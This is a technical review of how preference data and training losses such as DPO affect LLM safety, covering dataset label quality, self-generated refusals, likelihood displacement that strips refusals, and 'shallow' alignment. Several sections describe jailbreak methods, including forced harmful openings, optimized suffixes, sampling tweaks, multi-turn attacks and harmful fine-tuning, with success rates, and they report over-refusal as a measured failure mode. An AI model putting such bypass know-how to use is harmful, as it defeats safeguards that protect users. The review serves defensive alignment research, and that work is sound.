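Very few pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF or HH-RLHF have an unsafe response marked as better than a safe one, so Kumar and colleagues overstate the problem when they call the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF "effectively inverted". The usual fault is that both responses are safe or both are unsafe, so the pair doesn't teach the model to distinguish the two. Anthropic collected part of HH-RLHF to train helpfulness, so many of its safe pairs are probably just better and worse answers to ordinary questions, which are fine for that purpose but nearly useless for safety DPO.

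The judge mistakes harmful responses for safe ones more often than the reverse. Two of the researchers checked 200 responses from their trained and untrained models, 100 that the judge had rated safe and 100 that it had rated unsafe. They disagreed with 13 of the safe ratings and one of the unsafe ratings. If the error rates are similar on the datasets, the 82.2% is slightly too low, the 87.2% is too high, and roughly one in eight of the chosen responses that survived the filter might be harmful.

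Requiring a clear contrast between safe and unsafe responses can eliminate most of a large public dataset. Kumar and colleagues kept 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs they judged, or about 12%. They didn't train on the unfiltered pairs for comparison, but Guan and colleagues got much better results from their filtered subset, which suggests that the loss is worth accepting.

Many studies still use a dataset's labels without changing them. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) applied standard DPO to PKU-SafeRLHF, with the safer response as chosen. The resulting models responded safely to only 45.2% of AdvBench requests for Mistral 7B and 78.3% for Llama 3 8B. Bad labels probably don't fully explain these results, because a modified version of DPO reached 82.1% and 87.3% with the same dataset.

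### Refusals in the model's own words

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two ways they tried to get refusals for the preference pairs used to train a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. In both, the rejected response was the SFT model's ordinary response to an unsafe request. The chosen response was either a human-written refusal from a curated collection or a refusal that the SFT model generated using a system prompt with an instruction to refuse.

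The Bilibili team chose the second method. Human-written refusals had high perplexity under the SFT model, meaning the model gave their wording a low probability. According to the team, training on them inflated the refusal rate and caused catastrophic forgetting, a loss of abilities the model had learned earlier. With self-generated refusals, the model learned to decline unsafe requests without these side effects.

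The Bilibili team's account agrees with Wang and colleagues about the remedy but describes a different failure. Outside responses made the Bilibili model refuse too much, whereas in *More is Less* they left models too willing to help. One possible reason is that the human-written refusals were generic. In the team's example, the human text is a stock apology, while the model's own refusal is specific to the request. A model can learn to produce a stock apology without using the prompt at all. The two kinds of refusal therefore differed in specificity as well as origin, and the team gives no safety or over-refusal figures for the comparison. Safety was also only one part of a preference set of more than 100,000 pairs, so this is practical experience rather than a measured result on a small dataset.

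Other papers apply the same idea to SFT, particularly for reasoning models. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) argues that external safety examples can shift a model away from its usual way of responding, and that self-generated ones reduce this shift. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the model rewrites refusals from an existing dataset in its own words, keeping the decision to refuse and changing only the phrasing. This could be useful when a good collection of refusals already exists.

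Self-generated data are useful only if the model can refuse. *ThinkSafe* (2026), another method for reasoning models, notes that sampling responses to harmful requests can yield few usable refusals, so it prompts for them, much as the Bilibili team did. Without such prompting, a reward model may only be choosing the least harmful of several harmful responses. Even then, self-generated pairs don't guarantee success. One of the failed DPO attempts in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* used the model's own responses, and the developers finally got refusals from a dedicated round of SFT.

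### Selecting a few hundred examples

If a model learns little about safety from most pairs in a public dataset, a small set of well-chosen examples might work as well as the full dataset. The best recent evidence for this comes from SFT rather than preference pairs, so its numbers may not carry over to DPO.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, selected 700 examples from a set of 40,000 for two reasoning models. They first trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to estimate how likely the model was to refuse at each point in its reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the estimate was high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply just before the answer. They chose the examples with the largest drop. The idea is that these models already recognize harmful requests and only need training to refuse them.

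Each table cell gives the ASR for the 8B model, then for the 7B model. The JailbreakBench requests are plain, while the WildJailbreak requests are jailbreaks.

| SFT data | Examples | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% |
| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% |
| Selected by keyword rule | 21,566 | 1.0%, 2.5% | 5.2%, 2.4% |
| Selected by a judge model | 5,616 | 4.0%, 1.5% | 6.5%, 1.8% |
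| Selected by drop in refusal estimate | 700 | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% |

The 700 examples achieved most of the full set's reduction in ASR with about 175 updates instead of 10,000, and reasoning ability fell slightly less. Yin and colleagues call the results comparable, but the remaining ASR was two to six times as high as with the full set, which matters to anyone facing persistent attackers. The comparison also has no random set of 700 examples, so it is hard to know how much of the reduction came from the selection rather than from training on any 700 refusals.

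Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, did include random sets. They also started from a model with no safety training, a Llama 3.1 8B base model tuned only on ordinary instructions. They first varied the number of harmful requests answered safely, and measured how often the model gave unsafe responses to 2,000 held-out requests:

| Safety examples | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal |
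|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

The curve flattens at around 1,000 examples. However, the held-out requests came from the same synthetic dataset as the training examples, TRIDENT-Edge, so the model may have run out of new things to learn about that dataset rather than about harmful requests in general. The unsafe rate was also already so low at 600 examples that there was little room for improvement.

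Results on tests from other sources are more mixed. In the next table, the first two results columns show the ASR on jailbreak prompts from two public benchmarks, and the last shows the average over five over-refusal tests.

| SFT data | Examples | ASR, S-Eval | ASR, SALAD-Bench | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, random | 2,400 | 8.1% | 1.4% | 52.0% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, full | 19,000 | 7.3% | 1.2% | 49.2% |
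| WildJailbreak, random | 2,400 | 32.1% | 33.1% | 36.8% |
| WildJailbreak, full | 262,000 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 28.5% |
| Selected mixture | 2,400 | 12.5% | 3.2% | 27.7% |

For TRIDENT-Edge, a random 2,400 examples did almost as well as all 19,000. For WildJailbreak, which is more varied and includes many harmless prompts, the full set was clearly better. The pattern partly reversed on a Qwen model, where the full TRIDENT-Edge set cut the SALAD-Bench figure from 6.8% to 2.3%. When more data stops helping therefore depends on the dataset and the model, and 1,000 examples isn't a general threshold.

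Li, Yu and colleagues recommend the selected mixture. Half of it is harmful requests, which they chose with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics. They looked for features that are more active on harmful requests than on ordinary text, then repeatedly picked the request that added the most new features of this kind per word. In a separate test with 1,200 requests from a related dataset, this method gave an ASR of 17.3% on the S-Eval jailbreaks, compared with 24.3% for a random selection.

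Training settings may matter more than selection. Training on 2,400 randomly chosen requests from the same related dataset gave an ASR of 10.0% on S-Eval, lower than training on the 1,200 carefully selected ones. The random set was twice as large, but the learning rate was also ten times higher.

The other half of the mixture is harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful responses. When Li, Yu and colleagues made all 2,400 examples harmful requests instead, unsafe responses fell from 4.4% to 2.1% on average, but over-refusal rose from 27.7% to 56.5%. With only the harmless requests, over-refusal fell to 18.1%, but unsafe responses rose to 27.4%. Each dataset had the same number of examples, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference. This is fairly direct evidence that, at least for SFT, harmless requests that look harmful are worth including in a small safety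 dataset.

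## When training a model to refuse makes it refuse less

The poor datasets in the last section mostly failed to make models safer. Some preference pairs make models less safe by removing refusals they already had, even when every label is defensible. This happens because the DPO loss can fall while both the preferred and rejected responses become less likely.

In the earlier worked example, training raised the chosen response's log-probability from −20 to −15 and lowered the rejected one's from −18 to −28. Suppose instead that the chosen response falls from −20 to −25 and the rejected one from −18 to −38. Relative to the reference model, the chosen response loses 5 and the rejected one loses 20, so the margin is still 15 and, with β = 0.1, the loss is still about 0.20. A developer watching the loss couldn't tell the two runs apart, but in the second one the chosen response became about 150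 times less likely.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as training lowers the loss. Several groups had already noticed this, and Razin and colleagues asked where the lost probability goes.

When training makes one response less likely, some other responses must become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. This shift is often harmless. If the café owner's chatbot becomes less likely to use one refusal and more likely to use another, it still refuses to write the fake review. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign. They call it catastrophic when the probability shifts to responses much worse than the chosen one, such as the fake review itself.

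### A toy model with three words

A language model picks the next token by condensing the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token has its own list of numbers, here called its output vector. The token's score is the dot product of the two lists, and a higher score means a higher probability.

Suppose a model has only three possible answers and uses two-dimensional vectors, and DPO trains it to prefer "No" to "Never". DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction that most increases the score of "No" relative to "Never", which is the difference between their output vectors: (−1, 1) − (−1.5, 1) = (0.5, 0). Each token's score changes by the dot product of its output vector with that step. The starting probabilities in the table are invented.

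| Token | Output vector | Change in score per step | Probability at start | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 60% | 54% | 22% |
| Never (rejected) | (−1.5, 1) | −0.75 | 30% | 21% | 5% |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +0.5 | 10% | 25% | 73% |

Before training, the model was twice as likely to answer "No" as "Never". After training, it is more than four times as likely, so the DPO loss has fallen, but the model now usually answers "Yes". The vectors for "No" and "Never" are nearly the same, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share, including whatever marks them both as disagreement. The remaining direction points away from "Never" and happens to point toward "Yes".

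The toy keeps the output vectors fixed, whereas real training changes them too, and this helps the chosen token. Razin and colleagues proved that, with one prompt and one-token responses, the chosen token can't lose probability if only the output vectors change. The trouble comes from moving the hidden embedding. When both change, the chosen token's log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

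$$\langle W_{w}, W_{l} \rangle + \sum_{z \neq w,\, l} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, \langle W_z,\, W_{w} - W_{l} \rangle$$

Here $W_w$ and $W_l$ are the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, $W_z$ is the output vector of any other token $z$, and the angle brackets are dot products. The first term measures how similar the chosen and rejected tokens are. The second measures how far other likely tokens lie in the direction of the step. In the toy example, the first term is 2.5 and the second starts at 0.05, but the second grows as "Yes" becomes more likely.

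Real output vectors have thousands of numbers instead of two, but the geometry looks similar. For six combinations of model and words, Razin and colleagues split the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors into a part along the chosen token's vector and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles was larger in all six. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, it was about 20 times larger, so a step along the difference moves only slightly in the direction of "No".

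### "No", "Never" and "Yes" in real models

The team then ran the one-word experiment on three small models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. After a short round of SFT on such answers, each DPO run trained on one prompt and one pair of words for 100 steps. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over up to ten runs.

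| Model | Chosen, rejected | Fall in chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Other forms of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
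| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the two words were opposites, the probability moved to variants of the chosen word, such as the same word with a leading space or in lowercase. Some of it moved to the opposite answer only when the two words had similar meanings.

This happened early and didn't last. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained probability in all eight stable runs after five steps, by an average of 40 percentage points. By step 25, a lower-case "no" with a space in front had taken most of the probability. The effect was less consistent in the other two models. At step five, "yes" or "Yeah" was among the top gainers in only a few Gemma-2B runs, and for Llama-3-8B, each of the contrary words appeared in just one of five stable runs. The experiment shows that displacement can briefly reverse an answer, even with one prompt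 and one-word responses, but not that longer training leaves the model with the wrong answer.

Neither the SFT round nor the form of the DPO loss seems to be the cause. Without the SFT round, Gemma-2B still shifted towards "Yes" in seven of ten runs. The shift also appeared when the team repeated the experiments with IPO, a variant that targets a fixed margin instead of continually widening it.

### 370 pairs that removed refusals

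Refusals are much longer than one word, so the more important test used whole responses. Razin and colleagues started from two released chat models that already refused most harmful requests. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that a model should decline, and had each model generate two responses per prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model determined the preference.

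The team had 435 usable prompts and put 85% of them in the training set, which gives about 370 pairs per model. These are the refusal rates on the training prompts:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the about 65 prompts held out for testing. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain this, because the data contained only unsafe prompts and no pair favoured a harmful answer over a refusal.

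In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. One prompt, for example, was a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama-3-8B-Instruct declined twice, in slightly different words, and both times offered to help with something else. After DPO on pairs like this one, it wrote the email. As with "No" and "Never", both responses refuse, so the difference between them gives the model no training signal to keep refusing.

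When both responses in a pair are refusals, the choice of which to label as preferred makes little difference. The team got similar results when it chose at random instead of using the reward model. Refusal rates also fell when the team trained only on pairs of refusals and when it trained only on pairs of non-refusals.

Stock refusals may make the problem worse. Razin and colleagues showed mathematically that a chosen response loses more probability if the same response is the rejected one for another prompt. Chat models tend to reuse a few phrases when they decline, so nearly the same refusal can easily be chosen in one pair and rejected in another. The team didn't measure how often this happened.

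The drop in refusals took only one pass in batches of 32, or about 12 updates. A dataset this small can therefore still do harm, even though a few hundred pairs barely changed the model in the data curve from Guan and colleagues. That recipe made only two to four updates. Razin and colleagues used the highest of five learning rates that kept training stable, so a lower rate might do less damage. They also measured refusals after a single pass. The shift towards "Yes" in the one-word experiment was temporary, so more training might have brought some refusals back, or it might have removed more.

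### Scoring pairs by similarity

If similar responses cause displacement, a developer could look for them before training. Razin and colleagues derived a measure from their theory, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k},\; \sum_{k'} h^{l}_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $h^l_{k'}$ is the corresponding embedding for the $k'$-th token of the rejected response. The score is the dot product of the two responses' summed embeddings, minus the dot product of the chosen sum with itself. A higher score means a more similar pair and, according to the theory, more displacement.

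Longer responses have larger sums, so the basic score partly measures length. For the refusal experiments, the team used averages instead of sums. Suppose the average embedding of the chosen response is (3, 1). A rejected response with an average of (3, 0.9) gives 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, and one with an average of (1, 2) gives 5 − 10 = −5, so the first pair is riskier. The embeddings come from the model being tuned, so the same pair can be safe for one model and risky for another. Scoring a dataset takes one run of the model over the data and no training.

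To test the basic score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two general preference datasets and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, the chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, exactly in the predicted order, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final embeddings, didn't predict displacement.

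This is impressive for a formula that relies on such strong simplifications. The theory assumes that training can adjust every hidden embedding freely, covers only the change at a single instant, and sets a series of coefficients to one, when in practice about 69% of them are positive. However, pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response, and the team didn't compare the score with length alone, so some of its success on these datasets may come from length.

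### Filtering compared with an SFT term

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the loss of refusals. The first was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The second was to keep all the pairs and add an SFT term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The extra term always increases the chosen response's probability, and λ controls how strongly. The third approach replaced the model's own responses with responses from many other models, which people had labelled as refusals or non-refusals. In each of these pairs, the chosen response was a refusal and the rejected response was a non-refusal. The table shows the average change in the chosen response's log-probability.

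| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Fall prevented |
| DPO, lowest 5% by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Higher than with SFT term |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Higher than with SFT term |

The model refused more often after training on the filtered pairs than after training with the SFT term, even though the team had tuned λ to maximize the refusal rate. Filtering did not stop displacement, however, and the chosen responses still lost most of the probability they had lost with the full dataset. The SFT term made them more likely, so a developer who monitored only their log-probability would have chosen it over filtering and ended up with a model that refused less.

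This is probably because a model can word a refusal in many ways. If a pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer, the chosen refusal can harmlessly lose probability to other refusals. The SFT term protects the exact wording of the chosen response, but the loss still includes all the pairs that push the model in an unhelpful direction. When neither response in a pair is a refusal, the SFT term also makes a non-refusal more likely.

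Part of the benefit of filtering could come from training less. Five per cent of the 370 pairs is about 18, which fit into a single batch, so one pass amounts to one update instead of 12. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs, or about two updates, worked equally well, and beyond that the refusal rate fell. Training less can't explain the whole benefit, because one or two updates on useless pairs would at best leave the refusal rate unchanged, and here it rose. The pairs with two non-refusals also make up less than 30% of the data, so they provide four updates at most, and those were enough to lower the refusal rate. A random 5% of the pairs would have been a useful comparison.

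It is also unclear whether developers need the CHES score. In the SORRY-Bench data, it mostly flagged pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals. Anyone who has labelled the responses can remove such pairs directly, much as Guan and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues did with PKU-SafeRLHF. The score would be more useful if it could also find risky pairs among those that pass this simpler filter, but these experiments don't test that.

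The refusal rates cover neither jailbreaks nor harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. *DOG-DPO*, a later paper whose method also uses geometry to select safety pairs, tested for over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts from XSTest.

### How common the problem is

Displacement, DPO's tendency to drive the probability of both responses towards zero, is well established. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers on it. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still described it as a "critical issue" for methods of this kind.

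There is much less evidence that displacement can remove refusals. It comes mainly from Razin and colleagues' tests on two models with one set of prompts, though the result also held with IPO. They don't claim that this always happens, and they note that many developers have used DPO successfully. For general tasks, displacement may usually be harmless.

Other results in safety training also suggest that similar pairs don't always make a model refuse less. Most of Guan and colleagues' original pairs didn't contrast a safe response with an unsafe one, yet training on them still lowered the attack success rate (ASR). Other models wrote those responses and the labels marked the safer one, so the labels contained some information about harm even when both responses were bad. In Razin and colleagues' data, the choice between two polite refusals contained almost no such information. The worst case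 may therefore be specific to a model that already refuses well and then trains on its own refusals. This situation is common, because a developer who wants to harden a released chat model may well start by sampling from it.

Most of the later remedies change the training method instead of the data. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) nests one optimization problem inside another to control how probabilities shift. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* replaces the KL divergence with other divergences chosen to stop the collapse. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* favours small changes that both raise the chosen response's likelihood and lower the rejected one's, because a wider margin doesn't guarantee both. The paper suggests that a pair of similar responses can still contain useful information, even if a margin-based loss extracts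 it poorly. Other losses treat refusals and harmful text separately, which matters most at the start of a response.

The SFT term remains the simplest of these changes, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026) still uses it to anchor the chosen response. The same paper cites Li (2026), who compared 20 variants of DPO and found that none outperformed the original after correcting for multiple comparisons. A variant that doesn't outperform DPO overall could still protect refusals, but a new loss needs its own refusal test before a developer relies on it.

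Fixing the data has also worked at a larger scale. In *probe based data attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire examined a harmful behaviour that appeared in the OLMo 2 models during DPO. It ranked the preference pairs by how much each seemed to contribute to the behaviour, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and repeated the DPO stage. The retrained models responded harmfully less often on 120 held-out prompts. Swapping labels helped, which suggests a different cause from displacement, since swapping two equally good refusals would achieve nothing. Those pairs were probably teaching the harmful behaviour directly.

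### Pairs that are too similar and pairs that are too different

Razin and colleagues conclude that developers need pairs with "sufficiently distinct preferences". Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. Their most dissimilar pairs used GPT-4o's response as the chosen one and the model's own as the rejected one, and models trained on these pairs were far easier to misuse than models trained on self-written pairs.

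The two studies mostly don't conflict if they concern different kinds of difference between paired responses. In the first study, the two responses in each harmful pair were alike in whether they complied. The responses in the second study's bad pairs came from different sources and so differed in style. The studies suggest that a useful safety pair differs in whether the response complies with the harmful request and otherwise differs as little as possible, though neither study tested this inference directly.

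For the café owner's request for a fake review, two polite refusals would make a poor pair because both refuse. A long GPT-4o refusal with headings, paired with the chatbot's own plain fake review, would be better, but the chatbot could lower its loss by adding headings. The best pair would be a refusal and a fake review, both in the chatbot's own voice.

The inference also explains why the same method succeeded in one study and failed in the other. In both, the model wrote its own chosen and rejected responses. Wang and colleagues got their lowest ASR this way, while one of Razin and colleagues' models lost more than half of its refusals. But Wang and colleagues took the best and worst of several responses from models that had been through SFT only, whereas Razin and colleagues took two responses from chat models that already refused about three-quarters of the time or more. Wang and colleagues'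 procedure was much more likely to pair a refusal with a harmful answer. Self-written pairs are therefore not safe in themselves, and they probably become riskier as the model improves.

The human-labelled pairs in Razin and colleagues' experiment are a partial exception. Their responses came from many models, so the style must have varied widely, yet refusals rose. Perhaps style was a less reliable shortcut because no single model wrote all the chosen responses or all the rejected ones. It could also mean that style matters less than Wang and colleagues believe, and that unchecked labels were the main fault in their worst datasets.

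Research on general preference tuning suggests something similar, though its results may not carry over to refusals. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that DPO has no learning signal when the chosen and rejected responses are nearly the same. *AIR* (2025) found that a moderate gap in quality works well, and that a pair rated 9 and 7 out of 10 is more useful than one rated 3 and 1. It attributes this to both responses in the better pair being competent but distinguishable. *DCRM* (2025), which proposes a measure of pair quality, describes earlier work in which a stronger model revised the rejected response into the chosen one, so that the two differed as little as possible.

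The Bilibili team's self-generated refusals apply that idea to safety. The rejected response is the model's ordinary one, and it still needs checking. A model that has learned to refuse will often refuse there too, which produces another pair in which both responses are refusals.

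## Refusals that depend on the first few words

When a preference pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer, the two responses usually differ from the first word. The model can therefore widen the margin between them mainly by changing how it begins its response. An attacker who controls the first few words of the response can then get around the training.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) calls this problem "shallow safety alignment" and argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Its experiments use Llama 2 and early Gemma models, which are now old. Several newer training methods try to fix the problem.

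### How far into a response the training reaches

Qi and colleagues tested models on 330 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a public test set. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with one of two stock refusal phrases. They also took the pretrained Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, and started each of its responses with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A pretrained model will usually continue a refusal once it has begun one, so safety training could produce most of its visible effect just by making those first words likely.

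They then compared each chat model with its pretrained version. For each request, they took a harmful answer and, at every position, gave both models the request and the answer so far. The KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would.

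Part of this pattern may arise because later tokens are easier to predict from the text before them, so any two language models will tend to agree more there. Qi and colleagues found stronger evidence by forcing the start of the chat model's answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful responses without an attack, but when its answers began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate (ASR) was 42.1%. With 40 tokens, it was 57.0%.

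The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose a pretrained model responds to harmful requests with words of agreement 80% of the time, and after that opening completes the harmful answer 90% of the time. It then gives the harmful answer 72% of the time. Safety training could cut the probability of the opening to 0.1% and leave the 90% unchanged. The model would look safe on plain requests, giving the harmful answer less than once in a thousand responses, but an attacker who supplied the opening would still get the harmful answer 90% of the time.

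Ordinary training does little to change the second number. SFT examples don't include refusals that start halfway through a harmful answer. In RLHF, the model trains on its own responses, and once these begin with refusals, it rarely produces a partly harmful response for the reward model to penalize. DPO trains on complete harmful responses, but its loss sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so a large change in the first few can be enough to lower the loss. In the first worked example of the DPO loss, the refusal's log-probability rose by 5 and the harmful answer's fell by 10, and both changes could have come from the opening words alone.

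The same weakness helps explain other attacks. Suffix-optimization attacks typically search for text that makes the model more likely to begin its response by agreeing. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful examples also changed its predictions most for the first few tokens, which may be why such training removes refusals so quickly.

### Teaching a model to stop partway

Qi and colleagues tried to extend the training past the first few words of a response with what they call safety recovery examples, which start as a harmful answer and then break off into a refusal. For the café owner's fake review, an example might begin by praising the anniversary dinner and then switch, mid-sentence, to declining to pose as a customer. Neither human writers nor the model would normally produce such text, because it is incoherent.

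They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests of this kind. Half the time, the refusal came at the start. In the other half, it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the loss covered only the refusal, so the model didn't learn to write the harmful part. They also trained on ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier responses, to keep its other behaviour stable. This is SFT, not preference tuning, but it has a small data budget and uses the same data as preference tuning would: a request, a refusal and a harmful response.

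| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

In the last attack, the attacker varies how randomly the model picks its tokens and tries repeatedly. The model's score on a general test of response quality hardly changed. Forced openings almost stopped working, as expected, since the training closely imitates them. The suffix results are better evidence for the theory because no training example contained a suffix, but nearly a fifth of the suffix attacks still succeeded.

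In later tests, the same kind of training again worked well against forced openings but did little against multi-turn attacks, which lead up to the harmful request over several messages. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The ASR of forced openings fell from 54.7% to 7.1% on Llama and from 34.6% to 1.0% on Gemma. The ASR of multi-turn attacks fell only from 52.1% to 51.1% on Llama and from 55.4% to 50.5% on Gemma. A model that can break off a harmful answer may still fail to recognize a request that becomes harmful gradually.

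### Protecting the opening during later fine-tuning

If the opening carries most of the safety training, protecting it should help a model keep its refusals when a developer fine-tunes it on something else. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual SFT loss with one that resists change at chosen positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

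Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example response, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}$ is a frozen copy of the chat model. Compared with ordinary SFT, this loss multiplies each token's effect on the model by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the frozen copy. A larger $\beta_t$ makes the weight shrink faster. The team set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token's log-probability has risen by 2, the weight is about 0.04 with $\beta_t = 2$ but still 0.90 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. The first few tokens therefore stay nearly fixed while the rest of the response can change.

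Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 88.9% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the constrained loss. Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised the ASR from 1.5% to 23.4% with the ordinary loss and to 3.2% with the constrained loss. The summaries were nearly as good with the constrained loss, scoring 50.1 on word overlap compared with 51.7 for the ordinary loss. On school mathematics, where the ordinary loss did little damage to refusals, the constraint lowered accuracy by about four points.

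These results are fairly convincing evidence that refusals depend on the first few words of the response. The defence is limited, however, because it works only if whoever does the fine-tuning chooses this loss. A company that fine-tunes its own models for customers can require it, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss. The ASRs after harmless fine-tuning were also measured on plain harmful requests, whereas in the experiments by Guan and colleagues, such fine-tuning weakened refusals mainly under jailbreaks.

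### Separate terms for refusals and harmful text

Zhao and colleagues traced part of the problem to the DPO loss. They looked at its gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model, and treated a response as a single token for simplicity. The gradient raises the refusal's score and lowers the harmful response's score. Both changes have the same weight, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the margin. Rafailov and colleagues included this weight to keep the model from degenerating.

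DPO gives a pair less weight as the margin between its two responses grows, so it can almost stop reinforcing a refusal that is no more likely than when training began. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that training has lowered the harmful response's log-probability by 10 without changing the refusal's. The margin is then 10, and the weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the loss doesn't penalize responses outside the pair, so these can gain probability at the refusal's expense, much as in likelihood displacement.

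Their replacement, dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), gives the refusal and the harmful response separate terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, y_{l,<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The first term is SFT on the refusal $y_w$, given the request and a random-length opening $y_{l,<k}$ of the harmful response, which is essentially Qi and colleagues' recovery example. Its effect fades only as the refusal becomes likely, regardless of how likely the harmful response is. The second term, taken from an earlier method called negative preference optimization, makes the harmful response $y_l$ less likely than in the reference model. It has its own fading weight, which is useful because lowering the probability of harmful text without limit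 can wreck a model. The team also added ordinary SFT on harmless requests.

A second version, W-DOOR, compares a model already trained with DPO to the reference model and gives more weight to the refusal tokens that DPO made more likely. These tend to be the words where a response turns from complying to refusing. With the team's settings, a token that became 32 times more likely counts twice as much as one that didn't change.

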